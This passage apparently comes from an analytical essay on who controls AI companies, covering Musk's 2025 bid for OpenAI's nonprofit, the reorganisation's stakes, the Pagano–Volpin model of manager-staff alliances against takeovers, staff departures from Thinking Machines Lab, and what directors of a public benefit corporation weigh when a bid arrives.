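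The higher valuation costs this employee almost $6 million, so Musk could make the reorganisation more expensive for OpenAI's staff and investors without buying anything.

Musk's side presented the offer as a test of fairness to the charity. Marc Toberoff, the group's lawyer, told BNN Bloomberg (2025) that OpenAI was already putting the charity's control of the business up for sale through its reorganisation. Newser's *OpenAI Board Rejects Bid by Musk-Led Group* reports that he also said the group would match or exceed any higher bid.

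The offer was weak evidence of what the nonprofit's interest was worth, though. The bidders could have lowered their price after seeing the accounts, and a competitor may pay extra to get control of a rival. A charity's directors don't have to accept the highest bid if they think the buyer would damage its mission, but they should be able to explain why refusing $97.4 billion in cash serves that mission better.

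The nonprofit kept control and received stock worth about $130 billion, a third more than Musk's group had offered. The offer may not have raised that amount, since OpenAI's valuation was climbing quickly and its directors had spent nearly a year in talks with two state attorneys general. At the $500 billion valuation used in October 2025, $97.4 billion would have bought 19.5% of the company, compared with the 26% the nonprofit received. The difference cost the other holders about $33 billion, but nobody outside the negotiations can say how much of it, if any, resulted from Musk's offer.

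### How the 2025 reorganisation divided OpenAI

OpenAI has published its ownership percentages only as of the closing in October 2025. Investors have since valued the company at $852 billion, and any new shares they bought will have diluted everyone else. The last two columns below illustrate this dilution by assuming that later investors ended up with 15% of the company and nobody else bought or sold.

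| Holder | October 2025 | Value at $500 billion | After 15% goes to new investors | Value at $852 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | 26% | $130 billion | 22% | $188 billion |
| Microsoft | About 27% | $135 billion | 23% | $196 billion |
| Staff, former staff and other investors | 47% | $235 billion | 40% | $340 billion |
| Later investors | – | – | 15% | $128 billion |

Brockman testified in May 2026 that the Foundation held more than $150 billion of equity, which is at least 17.6% of the $852 billion valuation. Its stake was therefore probably between 18% and 26%, and was worth more than at the closing even if the percentage had fallen.

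#### Who gained from the end of the profit caps

Removing the caps on profit matters most if OpenAI becomes enormously successful. Suppose a first-round investor put in $10 million, with a cap of 100 times that amount, and the investment returned $3 billion. Under the old rules, the investor would have kept $1 billion and the nonprofit would have received $2 billion. Now the investor keeps all $3 billion.

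According to Fortune (2025), critics said money meant for charity could end up with OpenAI's investors, co-founders and employees. They have a point if OpenAI becomes extremely successful. But under the caps the nonprofit might have waited a very long time for any money, whereas it now owns stock that rises in value along with other shareholders' stock. In *Built to benefit everyone*, Taylor (2025) announced that the Foundation would start with a $25 billion commitment to health research and protection against AI's risks.

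The Foundation also has a warrant, a right to buy more shares at a set price, which will give it significant additional equity if OpenAI's share price is more than ten times higher after 15 years. That would make OpenAI worth over $5 trillion, even if it issued no more shares. The warrant gives the charity part of the gain if OpenAI is extremely successful, but OpenAI hasn't said how many shares it covers, so staff can't work out how much it might dilute them.

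#### How investors without board seats got their way

SoftBank appointed no directors at OpenAI, but it had influence because OpenAI wanted its money. SoftBank could have cut its $30 billion investment to $20 billion if OpenAI hadn't reorganised, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Restructures Into For-Profit Company, Retains Nonprofit Control*. SiliconANGLE's *Newly completed OpenAI restructuring gives Microsoft $135B stake* (2025) gives a figure of $22.5 billion, which was probably the part SoftBank hadn't yet paid.

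OpenAI's board could legally have refused to reorganise, but refusing might have cost the company $10 billion. OpenAI also wanted Microsoft's support, which came with a new agreement. OpenAI announced the agreement on the day the reorganisation closed (OpenAI, 2025). Microsoft kept access to OpenAI's technology until 2032, so anyone who buys OpenAI before then would have to share its most valuable product with a competitor.

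#### What the attorneys general required

The attorneys general of California and Delaware could have gone to court to stop the reorganisation. They required a mostly independent board that considers only the mission on safety matters, and required the Foundation to keep its focus on safety and security. Gioino reports that the Foundation's safety committee can veto decisions in that area.

The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, sits only on the Foundation's board and attends the operating company's meetings without a vote. OpenAI promised that a second Foundation director would do the same within a year. These two directors owe no duty to the company's shareholders, so they may find it easier to object to a profitable deal.

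The Foundation alone appoints OpenAI's board, so a buyer who acquired every other share in the company still could not choose any directors. The Foundation can therefore block a takeover, but it may not be able to complete one alone, because Delaware law normally requires stockholders to approve a merger too.

These protections could change. Jesse Fried told Gioino that if OpenAI's structure made it hard to list at a good price, he wouldn't be surprised if the company asked the attorneys general to modify the agreement. If they agreed, investors would gain influence over the board without a takeover bid.

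### Why managers and staff may resist a buyer together

Staff usually want higher pay and managers want lower costs, so one might expect staff to welcome a buyer who would replace the managers. Pagano and Volpin (2005), in *Managers, Workers, and Corporate Control*, explain why they often don't. In their model, a company can get people to work hard by supervising them closely or by paying them enough that they fear losing their jobs. The lowest wage that works is

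*w = w₀ + c/q*

where *w₀* is what a worker could earn elsewhere, *c* is the cost to the worker of making an effort, and *q* is the chance that a manager catches somebody who doesn't.

Suppose a worker could earn $100,000 elsewhere and would need $10,000 to make up for the effort of working hard. If managers catch one slacker in five, the company must pay $150,000 to keep the worker from slacking. If they catch half, it only has to pay $120,000. With 1,000 workers, the closer supervision saves $30 million in pay.

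A manager who owns 1% of the company gains $300,000 from that saving. If avoiding the work and unpopularity of close supervision is worth $1 million to them, they will pay the higher wages, mostly with other shareholders' money. An outsider who buys half the company would gain $15 million a year from stricter supervision, so they would impose it and cut pay. Workers therefore prefer the existing manager, and can trust a promise of good wages because the manager also benefits from keeping it.

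The manager can use this preference in two ways. The manager can sign long-term contracts that a new owner can't renegotiate, which reduces what a buyer can gain from a takeover. Pagano and Volpin call this a "shark repellent". The manager can also sell shares to staff, who act as "white squires" by refusing to sell them to the buyer.

Suppose the 1,000 workers together own 20% of the shares and the buyer needs their stake. A takeover that saves $30 million on wages makes their shares worth $6 million more but costs them $30 million in pay, so they will sell only if the buyer pays $24 million more than their shares will be worth afterwards. The buyer can't profit from this, because other shareholders won't sell for less than the post-takeover value either, so it gains only on shares it already owned. On an existing 10% stake, that gain is $3 million, which doesn't cover the extra $24 million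 for the workers.

American companies have used staff shareholdings to resist takeovers. Under a 1987 Delaware law, a buyer who passed 15% of a company's stock had to wait three years to complete a takeover unless they acquired 85% of the stock or won special approval. A staff plan that held more than 15% could therefore delay a takeover. Pagano and Volpin report that Polaroid was the first to use such a plan, against a bid from Shamrock Holdings, and that many companies copied it.

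Later evidence fits the theory. *Employee-Manager Alliances and Shareholder Returns from Acquisitions* found that large employee voting rights protected managers from takeovers and let them make acquisitions that reduced their company's value. Employees supported only managers who treated them well.

#### How well the theory fits AI labs

OpenAI had such an alliance between its chief executive and its staff in 2023. Altman had no direct equity in the company and clearly valued running it, the staff were extraordinarily well paid, and nearly all of them threatened to resign to get him back. But the threat to Altman's position came from the board rather than a buyer, and OpenAI's investors also wanted him back, whereas in the theory shareholders and managers are on opposite sides.

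High pay at AI labs also has a different cause. In Pagano and Volpin's model, managers overpay because they own little stock and want a quiet life. AI labs pay researchers so much mainly because Meta or another lab would otherwise hire them. A buyer who cut their pay or supervised them more strictly would soon have fewer researchers, so there is little money to save. An AI lab's protection from an unwanted buyer is its staff's freedom to leave, almost the opposite of the long-term contracts in the model.

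Stock can also weaken the alliance between managers and employees. The average Anthropic employee held about $44 million of stock and awards at the IPO price. If a buyer offered 30% more and honoured the unvested part, that employee would gain about $13 million, enough to make up for many years of lower pay. A recent recruit with little stock has much more reason to side with the managers, unless the new owner is likely to grant generous stock awards in future.

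Pagano and Volpin suggest in passing that long-term commitments to charities can deter a buyer by reducing the possible profit and giving managers more allies. Anthropic's matching of staff pledges and its Public Benefit Fund may do both, although the founders' voting majority already makes a hostile bid almost hopeless.

The theory also leaves out what the company makes. A researcher might oppose a sale to a lab with a poor safety record even if the lab promised to double their salary, or support a sale because the buyer has more computing power.

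### Whether a dispute over a sale split Thinking Machines Lab

Murati founded Thinking Machines Lab after leaving OpenAI, and in July 2025 it raised about $2 billion at a $12 billion valuation. In January 2026 two of its co-founders, Barret Zoph and Luke Metz, and an early researcher, Sam Schoenholz, returned to OpenAI. Some accounts connect their exit to Murati's refusal to sell the company.

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, offered to buy Murati's company in 2025, and when she declined, Meta tried to recruit more than a dozen of her staff, according to NDTV's *What Meta Did After Mira Murati Rejected Mark Zuckerberg's Offer*. Murati said at first that nobody had accepted, but Andrew Tulloch, another co-founder, left for Meta later that year.

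The link between a possible sale and the January departures comes from Infinity Compliance's *Twist and turns at AI startup Thinking Machines*, an uncredited reprint of a news report. It reports that the three men had urged Murati to make a deal and were deeply unhappy because the company was slow to release products and was struggling to raise money at a $50 billion valuation. Meta had discussed buying the company, and Murati had grown closer to Anthropic's chief executive, but neither led to a deal.

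Other accounts emphasise different disagreements. According to *The Messy Human Drama That Dealt a Blow*, a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times, the three men told Murati on 12 January that they disliked the company's direction and asked her to put Zoph in charge of all technical decisions. She fired Zoph two days later. Murati told staff there had been problems with trust and with his performance and conduct. Zoph called any such explanation false and said the company dismissed him only after learning he planned to leave.

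Money may explain the departures better than either side's complaints do. *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati’s $12 billion startup* (Kahn and Goldman, 2026) quotes a former OpenAI researcher in touch with the startup's staff, who said the departures had "more to do with money than otherwise" and that OpenAI was offering "insane packages". The researcher also said that unclear product plans had frustrated staff, though the startup had recently resolved this. Kahn and Goldman add that a young lab may struggle to get enough computing power, and that its stock is riskier than that of a company about to go public.

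The dispute over a sale was probably real, but it was one complaint among several, and the evidence doesn't establish that it caused the split. Zoph had been talking to Altman about returning since October, so the January meeting may have been a last attempt to change the company before leaving. The explanations also overlap, because someone who doubts that a start-up can raise money, buy chips or release a product has good reasons to want a sale, and the same reasons to take a job elsewhere if the founder won't sell.

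Murati's refusal may still have paid off for those who stayed. In September 2026 the company was in talks to raise money at a valuation of at least $40 billion, more than three times its July 2025 valuation, according to The Information's *Thinking Machines Lab In Talks to Raise Billions*. By November, though, a third of the team had left, according to Стаценко's Russian news article *Стартап бывшего техдиректора OpenAI Миры Мурати готовится привлечь $5 млрд*. Metz didn't stay long at OpenAI either. MediaPost's *Meta Hires Thinking Machines Lab Co-Founder For 'Superintelligence' Efforts* (2026) reported in August that he had joined Meta.

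### What directors must weigh when a bid arrives

When Musk's group made its offer, a statement on OpenAI's behalf, quoted by BNN Bloomberg, described the mission as the nonprofit directors' "sole fiduciary duty". The directors of a public benefit corporation, by contrast, must weigh the stockholders' financial interests as well as the public's interests.

Suppose two buyers bid for an AI company that is a public benefit corporation. One offers $500 billion and will keep the company's safety team, while the other offers $550 billion and plans to disband the team. Directors selling control of an ordinary company would normally have to take the higher offer. A public benefit corporation's directors could accept the lower one if they had studied both, had no personal interest in the decision, and reasonably judged that the extra safety was worth the difference. An employee who owned 0.01% of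 the company would then receive $5 million less, assuming every share received the same price.

The same directors could also take the $550 billion if they decided that the stockholders' extra $50 billion outweighed the loss of safety.

To make an informed choice, they would need to know not only the price but also whether the researchers would stay, what the buyer would do with unreleased models, and how it would treat unvested stock. They should also ask who could enforce the buyer's safety promises after the sale, since the old board will usually have gone. A weekend is hardly enough time to find all this out, which is one reason to be wary of the merger talks OpenAI's directors held with Anthropic in 2023.

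Directors with no stock may have a financial reason to refuse even a good offer. If they receive $400,000 a year in cash and the buyer will replace them, they gain nothing from the sale and lose their fees.

If OpenAI received a takeover bid, its directors could consider stockholders' interests when judging the price, but only the mission when judging what the buyer would do about safety. The Foundation would then have to decide, as a charity, whether money from a sale would do more good than keeping control of the company.

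At Anthropic, either the trust's directors or the founders could probably stop a sale that most investors wanted.

Directors who refuse a bid also have to consider that the buyer may instead recruit the company's best people one by one, which doesn't require the board's consent and pays the company's shareholders nothing. Meta never bought Thinking Machines Lab, but by August 2026 it had hired two of its co-founders.
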